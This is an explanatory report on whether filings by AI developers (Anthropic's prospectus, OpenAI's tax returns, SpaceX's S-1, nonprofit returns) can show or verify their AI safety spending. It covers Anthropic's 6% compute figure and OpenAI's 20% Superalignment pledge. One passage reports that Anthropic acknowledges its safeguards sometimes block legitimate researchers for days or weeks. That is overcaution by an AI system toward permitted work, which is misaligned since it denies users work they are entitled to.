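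Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic was more optimistic. It said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, and it described its culture as one where capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Both accounts can be true, because the same research can improve safety and the product while still using chips that are then unavailable for other work. The two passages also serve different purposes, since a company describes its strengths in a prospectus to attract investors and lists risks partly so that investors can't later claim it concealed them.

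Anthropic's cash and spending commitments give context for the phrase "limited funds." On 30 June 2026, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost fifteen times what it had spent on computing and infrastructure in the previous six months. But by the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to the National Law Review.

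In the short run, though, computing power was probably scarcer than money. Anthropic had over $130 billion available but still paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter, presumably because it could not get enough under its cheaper contracts. Its safety teams therefore probably compete more for computing power and skilled researchers than for money.

### Donations and the public benefit fund

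The largest sum in the filing with an obvious link to the public good is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges, which Anthropic recorded in the third quarter of 2026 for a programme that matches donations to charity. This is about 49 times the total grants that the OpenAI Foundation awarded in 2025, though the comparison is rough because a company can record a charge well before a charity receives anything.

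Some of these donations may go to organisations that research AI safety, but Anthropic did not have to list recipients and purposes because a prospectus has no equivalent of Form 990's Schedule I. Counting the $2.0 billion as safety spending would be a mistake even if many of the recipients are safety groups, because the money does not pay for safety work on Anthropic's own models.

The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that the founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 5% would be worth $100 billion, about three-fifths of the OpenAI Foundation's total assets at the end of 2025. According to Mowshowitz, the fund will hold Class N shares, which have no vote while the fund owns them, so it could not use its stake to press Anthropic for information or a larger safety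 budget.

"Public benefit" covers much more than safety. If the fund adopted the five goals of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, it could spend all its money on prosperity and health and none on safety research. If the fund were a tax-exempt charity, it would have to file a Form 990 listing its US grants, which outsiders could then classify, as they can with OpenAI's grants for 2024.

### Liability for false statements

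Numbers in a prospectus have stronger legal backing than numbers in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it contained a material false statement, meaning one important to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Rijo reports that Anthropic's cover page lists 22 underwriters, each of which therefore had its own reason to ask where the company's numbers came from.

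Investors who relied on a false number in a blog post would usually have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about its accuracy. People who never bought shares could not normally sue under securities law, though a consumer protection agency might act against a deceptive claim.

Section 11 also covers omissions, but only of facts that a rule required the company to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled by something else in the document. The SEC's rules call for accounts, risks and a description of the business, but have no item for safety spending. Leaving out the amount probably doesn't make "resource-intensive" misleading either, because the phrase would be true at almost any level of spending. If Anthropic had claimed to spend more on safety than any competitor, it would have needed evidence for the claim.

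The materiality test gives Anthropic another reason not to disclose its safety spending, because the test is based on what matters to investors. A safety budget of $500 million in the first half of 2026 would have been about 3% of operating costs. An investor interested in profits might reasonably not care whether it was $400 million or $600 million, though the public might care a great deal.

Publishing a target would be even riskier. Federal law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. If Anthropic had promised in its prospectus to use 10% of its computing power for safety in 2027 and then used 6%, stockholders might have sued.

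SEC staff can ask a company to support its claims before an offering goes ahead. The National Law Review explains that companies often respond by revising the text, although not every revision comes from such a request. The SEC normally publishes these letters no earlier than 20 business days after it completes a review. They could show whether SEC staff asked Anthropic for evidence about safety and how the company answered.

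### Access to internal figures

Anthropic's directors can inspect its internal records, so the people who elect them have the best chance of learning what it spends on safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the choice. Stockholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the stockholder votes through a single Class F share. Ordinary investors get the public filings and a limited right under Delaware law to inspect records.

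Gadinis thinks the Trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission. He told the Associated Press that the trustees can't make everyday decisions, and that if they disagree with the directors, they would have to go through the effort of removing them and might not be able to remove a majority. If the trustees thought the safety budget was too small, they could object in their yearly commentary but could not increase the budget themselves.

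He is more hopeful about the effects of listing. He expects Anthropic to release much more information because many people will ask it questions, and it will want to build trust with investors as well as comply with securities law. This is plausible for subjects that affect the share price, such as computing contracts. Safety spending will get the same attention only if investors think it affects profits, for example after a serious accident. Answers to analysts' questions would also be unaudited.

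### Reactions to the filing

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The Los Angeles Times columnist instead found it remarkable how strongly Anthropic warned investors, including about human extinction. Mowshowitz is comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic has said about AI risk elsewhere, while the columnist is comparing it with other companies' prospectuses.

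Mowshowitz's point about costs is harder to dismiss, because a company that wanted investors to expect expensive safety decisions could have given them some idea of how much those decisions might cost. Anthropic declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, citing the quiet period, when federal rules restrict what a company can say outside its prospectus. It also declined to comment to Reuters on the September draft.

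Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI bill. Amodei listed steps that had been costly for the company, including very strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the 5% stock contribution. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost.

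Most of that cost would never appear in an expense line. When Anthropic turns away a customer or postpones a model, it loses revenue it might have earned, which its accounts don't record. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, The Indian Express reports. Such a delay could cost more than a year of alignment research does, without adding anything to reported safety spending.

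Kreps says "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. For example, she says competition from Chinese open-source models that answer dangerous questions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider their restrictions. A yearly figure for safety spending would help outsiders notice if Anthropic responded by cutting its research or testing. It would be much less useful if the company loosened its filters, since a filter that blocks fewer requests can cost just as much to run.

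## Can the developers' own safety figures be checked against their filings?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work used 6% of its research computing power during one week in July. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Readers can use Anthropic's accounts to convert the 6% roughly into dollars, but not to confirm it. No filing could have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise.

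### What Anthropic measured

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published on 17 September 2026. It covers how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human help), and how the company divides its computing power.

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety took about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

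The 6% therefore covers alignment research and testing but not the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, because those run on computing power that serves customers. It is less clear whether research on security against theft counts. The filters also burden users. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes a passage from the *Public Benefit Report* in which Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate researchers and that verifying them can take days or weeks. No measure of Anthropic's own computing or spending would include that lost time.

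Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls both percentages conservative. Presumably it left out doubtful cases, so the true shares could be higher. Anthropic also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. Training a large model can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks, while a team studying a finished model may need only a few chips.

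The press has interpreted the 12% differently. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That sounds like the computing used to watch AI agents, which is a different activity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* interprets the 12% as the share of all research computing used for AI-driven research. Infobae, Business Today and Mint interpret it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which is probably right.

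On that reading, the two percentages limit how much computing AI-driven research could have used. Suppose all research used 100 units of computing, 6 of them for safety. If AI-driven research used 50 units, the 12% that went to safety would be 6 units, which is the total for all research, so it can't have used much more than 50. If it used 20 units, 2.4 of them went to safety, and the remaining 3.6 units of safety work were 4.5% of the other 80.

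The work counted in the 12% is therefore already included in the 6%, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The share may be higher within AI-driven research because training large models could account for much of the other research computing but little of the safety work.

### Converting the 6% into dollars

Six percent of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 is $537 million. That figure is too high because not all of the computing was for research.

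Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. It reached that figure by subtracting the $2.38 billion that Anthropic reported as the cost of serving paying customers, and up to $640 million that the outlet estimated for free access to Claude, from total computing costs.

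The table applies the 6% under three assumptions about what counts as research. The last column compares each result with Anthropic's operating costs of $16.98 billion for the same six months.

| Assumption | Research computing | 6% of it | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing was for research | $8.95 billion | $537 million | 3.2% |
| All computing except the cost of serving paying customers | $6.57 billion | $394 million | 2.3% |
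| All computing except the cost of serving paying customers and free users | $5.93 billion | $356 million | 2.1% |

The last row is the most reasonable of the three, but its estimate could be too low or too high. The cost of serving customers may include expenses other than computing, in which case research used more than $5.93 billion. But staff who use Claude for sales or accounting are not doing AI research. If such uses took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, 6% of the rest would be $320 million.

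Reading the 6% as safety's share of Anthropic's whole budget would overstate safety computing almost threefold. But the $356 million leaves out the researchers' pay, which could make a large difference. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, they would add $150 million over six months and bring the total to about 3% of operating costs. Both the number of researchers and their cost are invented for illustration.

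The dates don't match either, because the sample week was in July and the six months in the accounts ended on 30 June. At the average rate for the first half of the year, a week of research computing cost about $230 million, so safety's share of one week would be about $14 million. Reaching $356 million for the six months requires assuming that safety's share was the same every week.

That is a strong assumption because the share can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose safety teams use 6 units of computing every week. Their share is 6% in a week when research uses 100 units, but if a large training run raises the total to 200, their share falls to 3%. Safety computing for the half-year would come to $178 million if the share averaged 3%, and $534 million if it averaged 9%.

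The type of chip matters too, because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which differ in price and speed. If the 6% is a share of chip hours, and safety teams worked on chips that cost half as much per hour as the others, safety would account for about 3% of the chip cost.

### What a reader would still need

The accounts can turn Anthropic's percentage into a plausible range of dollar amounts, but they offer no way to test the percentage itself. To do that, an outsider would need at least the following:

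1. **Other weeks.** Anthropic published the figure about two months after the sample week, so it could have picked a favourable one. There is no evidence that it did, but figures for every week of the year would remove the doubt. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new metrics regularly.

2. **The unit and the total.** The reader needs to know whether the 6% is a share of chip hours, processing capacity or cost, and how much research computing there was in all.

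3. **The sorting rules and who applied them.** Someone had to decide which computing jobs were safety work, and many jobs serve two purposes. If Anthropic reclassified jobs that used another 2% of research computing as safety, its share would rise to 8% and the estimate for the half-year from $356 million to $474 million, without any new work.

4. **Staff time and cost.** A count of safety researchers and their total pay would fill the largest known gap in the computing figure.

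Mint reports that Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages for its separate measurement of how much research Claude does. According to Business Today, the company acknowledged that AI developers have no standard methods for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work is risky. Both problems could affect a safety figure. If a model sorted the computing jobs, for example, an outsider would want to see how often people agreed with its choices.

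Outside evaluators may eventually check the 6% figure. Anthropic wrote in the September post that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It expects them to monitor metrics such as these. If they could see the computing logs and staff lists, they could check the figure far more directly than a financial auditor, who examines the cost of research but not whether each experiment was for safety. Anthropic announced the plan alongside the figure, so these evaluators had not checked it before publication.

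Anthropic's first annual report, due in 2027, should somewhat improve the conversion into dollars because it will cover costs for all of 2026, the year that includes the sample week.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, with co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike in charge. The announcement, which Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes, set a goal of solving the problem within four years and said OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

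*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the sentence from the same announcement differently, as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The four years are a deadline for the research in the first version, but here they seem to be the period over which OpenAI would provide the computing power. A source told Kahn that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount, and described several possible readings.

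The table shows how much those readings differ if the computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could provide 100 units a year. The last column gives the amount due when the team closed in May 2024, about ten months later, if OpenAI provided each year's share evenly over the year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units per year | Total over four years | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
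| 5% every year | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 2, 2, 2 and 14 | 20 | 1.7 |

The amount due after ten months is ten times as large under the first reading as under the third. OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The wording also left open whether "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and whether computing used by other teams on the same problem counted towards "this effort".

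Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's normal computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

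The sources were anonymous, and people from a team that closed have reason to resent the company. But they also took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's separation agreements at the time allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources supported his account and said the problem grew worse after the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. One disagreed about the timing and said the shortage had existed from the start.

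Later coverage mostly relied on the same evidence. Quartz repeated Kahn's findings. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

This smaller percentage may refer to a different total from the one in the pledge. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the same amount would become a smaller share as the company acquired more chips. For 2% of its computing power in May 2024 to equal 20% of the July 2023 total, OpenAI would have had to expand tenfold in ten months. That is unlikely, and Kahn's sources said explicitly that the team fell far short of the original amount. A share of 1% to 2% could fit the third reading in the table, but the team no longer existed in the fourth year, when most of the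 computing power would have arrived.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions or immediately reply to Quartz. The closest it came to an answer was a few days earlier, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and stressed testing models under development. The passages Kahn quotes contain no computing figures. OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm the sources' account, though the company had records that could have disproved it.

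OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are not directly comparable. OpenAI promised part of a fixed amount of computing power to one research problem, while Anthropic measured the share of its research computing that went to several kinds of safety work in one week. If research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power, as Tom's Hardware estimates, the 6% is about 4% of the total. That is more than the 1% to 2% attributed to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but that estimate leaves out computing used by OpenAI's other safety staff.

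### Could any filing have settled the dispute?

The documents OpenAI had to file could not have shown whether it kept its pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team. The nonprofit's Form 990 for 2023 covers the first half-year of the pledge, but the computers belonged to OpenAI's business side, whose costs mostly stopped appearing on the return in 2019. Altman signed the 2023 return in November 2024, six months after the team closed. The 2024 return mentions Superalignment only as the purpose of grants to outside organisations.

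OpenAI's operating company was not yet a PBC, so it did not have to issue a benefit statement. Even if it had been a PBC and its board had adopted the 20% figure as a standard, Delaware's two-year deadline would have let it wait until July 2025 to report, more than a year after the team disbanded.

A prospectus would not have helped much either, as Anthropic's shows. If OpenAI had published audited accounts with $2 billion of computing costs for 2023, readers could have calculated that 20% was $400 million, but they could not have told whether the team had received $400 million or $20 million worth of computing.

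The useful records were internal. They were a list of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and the quarterly budgets and usage logs that showed what the team received until May 2024. With these, an accountant could have calculated within a few days the team's share under every reading of the pledge. The accountant could not have determined which reading OpenAI meant, because the pledge itself was ambiguous.

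### Evidence given under oath

A court can order a company to hand over internal records, and lawyers can question its managers under oath. They can also question former employees who would speak to a journalist only anonymously, because a private agreement not to criticise a former employer generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering.

When *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026, Zico Kolter testified about delayed models and Bret Taylor testified about the PBC's role in safety. Their testimony included facts that are not in OpenAI's tax returns, but neither gave figures for the money, staff time or computing power involved. The court may have received computing budgets as exhibits, but companies often persuade judges to seal commercially sensitive documents.

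Lawyers also have little reason to seek a safety budget unless it helps their case. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's treatment of its nonprofit mission, so a broken promise on safety could have been relevant, but the court could decide the case without a complete account of safety spending. By contrast, every filer answers the same questions on a tax form each year, whether or not there is a dispute.

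The two kinds of evidence therefore have almost opposite strengths:

| | Routine filings | Sworn evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Regular, usually yearly | Once, often years after the events |
| Subject | Set by the form or by securities rules | Set by the dispute |
| Reach | The filer, and related companies only where the rules say so | Any company or person the court can compel |
| Follow-up questions | Rare, and usually from a regulator | Routine, often from a hostile lawyer |
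| Public access | Good for Form 990 and prospectuses | Uneven, because judges can seal exhibits |
| Comparison over time | Possible if definitions stay the same | Usually impossible |

A witness may honestly misremember a percentage from three years earlier, so a budget document from the time is better evidence than testimony. Lying under oath is a crime, but so is deliberately signing a false tax return. The main advantage of a trial is that lawyers can ask about computing used for safety, which Form 990 doesn't cover.

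California's lawyers have already questioned OpenAI about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and they could reasonably ask how many people and how much computing power the company had assigned to preventing them. Some of the answers could become public if the state's lawsuit goes to trial, but they may stay in the state's files if the case settles first.

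## Do developers and safety groups with other legal forms disclose more?

Nonprofits that work only on AI safety disclose far more than the companies that build AI, because their total spending is a rough measure of safety spending. Among the companies, PBC status seems to make little difference. xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024, and its finances have since become more public because its new parent, SpaceX, filed a prospectus.

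### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk started xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law only requires a benefit corporation to use a standard that an outsider wrote. The article incorrectly says that the law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year.

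xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It had been a benefit corporation for less than a year and a half, so it may have owed only one benefit report. A summary of CNBC's coverage on Dailymotion says that xAI never published one. This is thin evidence, but it fits Murray's finding that most early benefit corporations had no report.

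Few people noticed the change at the time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, found it in xAI's corporate filings. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a PBC in court papers against OpenAI.

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that SpaceX recast its past accounts to include both businesses because all three companies were under common control. Investors therefore received figures for years when xAI was private and published no accounts.

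Those figures are too broad to show safety spending. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing xAI and X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If SpaceX published a safety cost for that unit, readers would need to know whether it included removing abusive posts from X. SpaceX's total revenue was $18.67 billion in 2025, so even a $100 million AI safety budget would have been only about 0.5% of revenue. Its lawyers could easily have considered that too small to matter to investors.

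SpaceX discussed AI safety as a source of legal risk in its initial S-1 filing. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists three laws that SpaceX named as risks for xAI: the European Union's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California and New York. SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could damage its reputation and draw scrutiny from regulators.

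SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for potential losses in lawsuits, which is the closest thing to a safety amount in the reported parts of its filing. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, part of this was for complaints that Grok had created sexualised images of people. The money would pay for the consequences of harm, not for making Grok safer. Accounting rules generally require a company to record a legal loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it, but have no similar rule for the cost of preventing the harm. A developer that spent nothing on filters and lost many lawsuits could therefore have a larger safety-related amount in its accounts than a careful competitor.

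The prospectus also seems to have omitted important information about xAI's staff. SOC Investment Group, which represents investors, complained in a letter about SpaceX's omissions. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the filing did not mention a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of departures. If investors had to ask about turnover across all of xAI, they were unlikely to learn how many people worked on safety.

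### Alphabet, Meta and smaller PBCs

Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, are also ordinary corporations. Both have been listed for many years and publish audited annual accounts. Like Anthropic, they don't have to report safety spending separately from other research and development costs. Their totals are even harder to interpret than Anthropic's because they include spending on products such as phones and virtual-reality headsets.

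In September 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Much of this work dealt with harmful posts and fake accounts rather than the safety of AI systems. It is still a useful precedent, because a company with no public benefit in its charter disclosed both its spending and its headcount. It did so under heavy public criticism, and outsiders could not trace either number to its records.

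Some smaller developers are PBCs, including Inflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which launched in February 2025. Neither has to publish accounts while it is private, and a Delaware PBC formed in early 2025 would not have to give its stockholders a first benefit statement until 2027.

### Nonprofits that work only on safety

Form 990 has no line for AI safety, but readers can estimate the safety spending of a nonprofit that works on nothing else. Its total expenses are an upper limit, and its program service expenses are a closer estimate. Readers still have to decide which programs count as safety work.

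Three such nonprofits are METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. METR tests advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Redwood develops ways to manage AI systems that might act against human interests. FAR.AI does technical safety research and supports other researchers. The table gives their 2024 expenses, with METR's total taken from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and the other two figures from Siviq.

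| Organisation | Total expenses | Spending that a strict definition would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $8,234,524 | Administration |
| Redwood Research | $2,922,498 | $275,139 for administration and $679,955 transferred to another nonprofit |
| FAR.AI | $8,602,996 | $1,085,613 for administration, $1,142,509 for a shared workspace, $1,460,000 in grants and about $1.96 million for other programs |

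METR alone spent more in 2024 than the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, which spent $7.8 million.

How much FAR.AI spent on safety depends on which of the programs in its return count. Its own research cost $2,956,925, or 34% of its expenses. Adding the $1.46 million it gave to other research projects brings the total to $4.4 million. If its Berkeley workspace and other programs also count because they help safety researchers exchange ideas, the total is $7.5 million. Readers can choose among these totals because FAR.AI listed its programs separately, whereas OpenAI put all its work into one entry.

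Revenue would be a much worse guide than expenses because donations arrive unevenly. Redwood had revenue of only $22,060 in 2024 and paid for its work from savings. FAR.AI received $24.3 million, almost three times what it spent.

These returns can also show spending on computing power. Filers must list their five highest-paid independent contractors that received more than $100,000. Redwood listed DigitalOcean ($297,902) and Lambda Cloud ($175,201) for "compute for research experiments", and OpenAI ($150,018) for access to its models. These payments total $623,121, or 21% of Redwood's expenses. Redwood's information technology line was only $269,966, so it must have recorded much of this cost elsewhere, probably under office expenses. The contractor list therefore gives a better minimum for computing costs than the expense grid, although it omits suppliers paid $100,000 or less.

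Redwood's payment to OpenAI was safety spending for Redwood but ordinary revenue for OpenAI. Money could be counted twice if a developer paid a nonprofit to test its models and both reported the cost as safety spending. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total revenue. Its earned revenue from all customers in 2024 was $429,091, or 1.8% of the total, so any double counting through its paid services would have been small.

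METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. Nonprofits aren't supposed to count donated services as expenses in their tax filings, so METR's reported expenses of $8.2 million understate the resources behind its tests.

Although METR is a nonprofit devoted entirely to safety, its return also leaves out some staff costs. Six of the people it lists received a total of $457,601 from related organisations in 2024, in addition to their pay from METR. METR began the year with no net assets, so this was probably its first year of operating separately, and the other payments may have come from the organisation it had just left.

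A change in a group's total expenses can also be a poor measure of the change in its safety research. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood's expenses fell 77%, from $12,590,834 in 2023 to $2,922,498 in 2024. Part of the drop reflects the separation of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that Redwood had been running, into its own nonprofit. The $679,955 in the table was a cash grant and building improvements that Redwood gave to the new nonprofit. Redwood's own research probably shrank too, since several technical staff left during 2023, but the totals don't show by how much.

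The returns also differ in how well outsiders can check them. An independent accountant audited FAR.AI's accounts for 2024, and the audited expenses match its return exactly, according to Siviq. FAR.AI posts its returns on its website, but the documents it lists there don't include its audited accounts. Redwood's figures have more detail about computing than FAR.AI's, but its accounts had no audit, review or compilation.

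Even audited accounts leave open what counts as safety spending. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*, available in the German parliament's lobbying register, show $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications and $5.0 million for payroll. Campaigning may lead to safer AI, but counting the institute's whole budget as safety spending would stretch the term much further than counting METR's would.

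### What developers pay for jointly

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is a nonprofit with the tax status of a trade association rather than a charity. It still has to file Form 990, which shows how much developers paid for this shared work.

The Frontier Model Forum's first return, for July 2023 to June 2024, reports $2,000,000 in membership dues and $1,026,420 in expenses, according to Siviq. If the four founders split the dues equally, each share was $500,000, which matches the amount the Forum was still owed at the end of the year. The dues were less than half of the $4.9 million in Superalignment grants that OpenAI's nonprofit made in 2024.

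The Forum spent $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising in that first year, together 36% of its expenses. It did not divide its costs between programs and administration, because trade associations don't have to fill in those columns. It had no audit. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives a rough split, with programs taking 55% of spending in one of its first two financial years and 61% in the other. Revenue rose to $3 million in the second year.

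Besides membership dues, the developers jointly fund research grants. The four founders and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant programme. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant helped pay for a set of 322 questions that tests whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus research.

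The Forum's first return lists no grants because another organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at the time. This also helps explain why OpenAI granted $1 million to Meridian Prime in 2024 for an "AI Safety Fund". The matching names make it very likely that the money went to this fund, which strengthens the case for counting it as safety spending.

The Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. If the Forum paid the November grants itself, its return for the year to June 2026 should list the US recipients and amounts. It signed its first return about seven and a half months after the financial year ended, so this one may appear in early 2027.

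### The effect of legal form

The AI Safety Fund allows an unusually direct comparison because developers with different legal forms contributed to it. OpenAI's probable contribution is visible because a nonprofit made it and had to name the recipient. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had no equivalent duty, and if their contributions were of similar size, they would have been combined with other spending in much larger expense lines.

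This advantage applies to grants and is much weaker for research a nonprofit does itself. Redwood's return for 2024 gives a usable estimate of its safety spending because all its research was about safety. OpenAI filed the same form for 2018, but safety was one part of a broader research programme, so the return doesn't give a usable estimate of safety spending.

How much a company must disclose depends more on whether it sells shares to the public than on whether its charter names a public benefit. SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a PBC, both had to publish audited accounts when they went public, but neither had to include a safety budget.

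The organisations with the most informative returns are very small. METR, Redwood and FAR.AI together spent $19.8 million in 2024. If safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research computing was typical of the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about $20 million worth of computing on safety every ten days during that period.

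## Could these filings carry a safety figure that outsiders could trust?

Existing law lets OpenAI and Anthropic put a safety spending figure in almost any of the documents they already produce. Outsiders would have good reason to trust that figure only if the developer also published its rule for counting costs that serve both safety and other purposes, and let someone independent check how it applied the rule.

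### Where a figure could go

| Route | Who must agree | Whose spending it could cover | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program line in Form 990 | The nonprofit's managers and board | The nonprofit's own | Anyone |
| Note in Part III or Schedule O of Form 990 | The same people, and the company if the numbers are its own | The nonprofit's and possibly the company's | Anyone |
| Resource standard in the benefit statement | The PBC's board | The PBC's and, if the board chooses, its subsidiaries' | Stockholders |
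| Charter or bylaw clause requiring publication and outside certification | Stockholders, and for the charter also the board | Whatever the benefit statement covers | Anyone |
| Condition set by an attorney general | The attorney general and the company, or a court | Any entity the agreement names | Depends on the terms |
| Voluntary note in an annual report | The company's managers and board | The company and its consolidated subsidiaries | Anyone, if the company is listed |

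The OpenAI Foundation could start by reporting its safety spending on Form 990. The 2025 form's expense grid, the IRS's *Statement of Functional Expenses* (2026), still separates program costs from management and fundraising but doesn't break them down by program, so safety spending would have to go in Part III. OpenAI filled in only the first program line there for 2024. It could have used that line for its $6.26 million in AI safety grants, including the one to Meridian Prime, and the second line for its $1.35 million in other grants. The Foundation could still divide its 2025 grants this way by amending the return and listing the changed lines in Schedule O.

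The Foundation could also use Schedule O to explain what it counts as safety. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule O (Form 990)* (2024) require each note to relate to a particular line of the form, so this one would refer to the program line in Part III.

The IRS lets a charity use the program description in its return to report the value of services and facilities it received for free, provided it leaves them out of the expense total. The Foundation could use the description to disclose the value of any staff and computing power the company lends to the Safety and Security Committee. It could probably add the company's own safety spending, since it already reports the company's research there. The company would have to supply that figure, and the officer who signs the return would be vouching for it under penalty of perjury, because the declaration covers accompanying schedules and statements.

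The benefit statement is a more natural place to report the companies' own spending. At an ordinary board meeting, a majority of directors could adopt a standard based on money, staff time or computing power. The OpenAI Foundation could press for such a standard at OpenAI because it appoints the directors.

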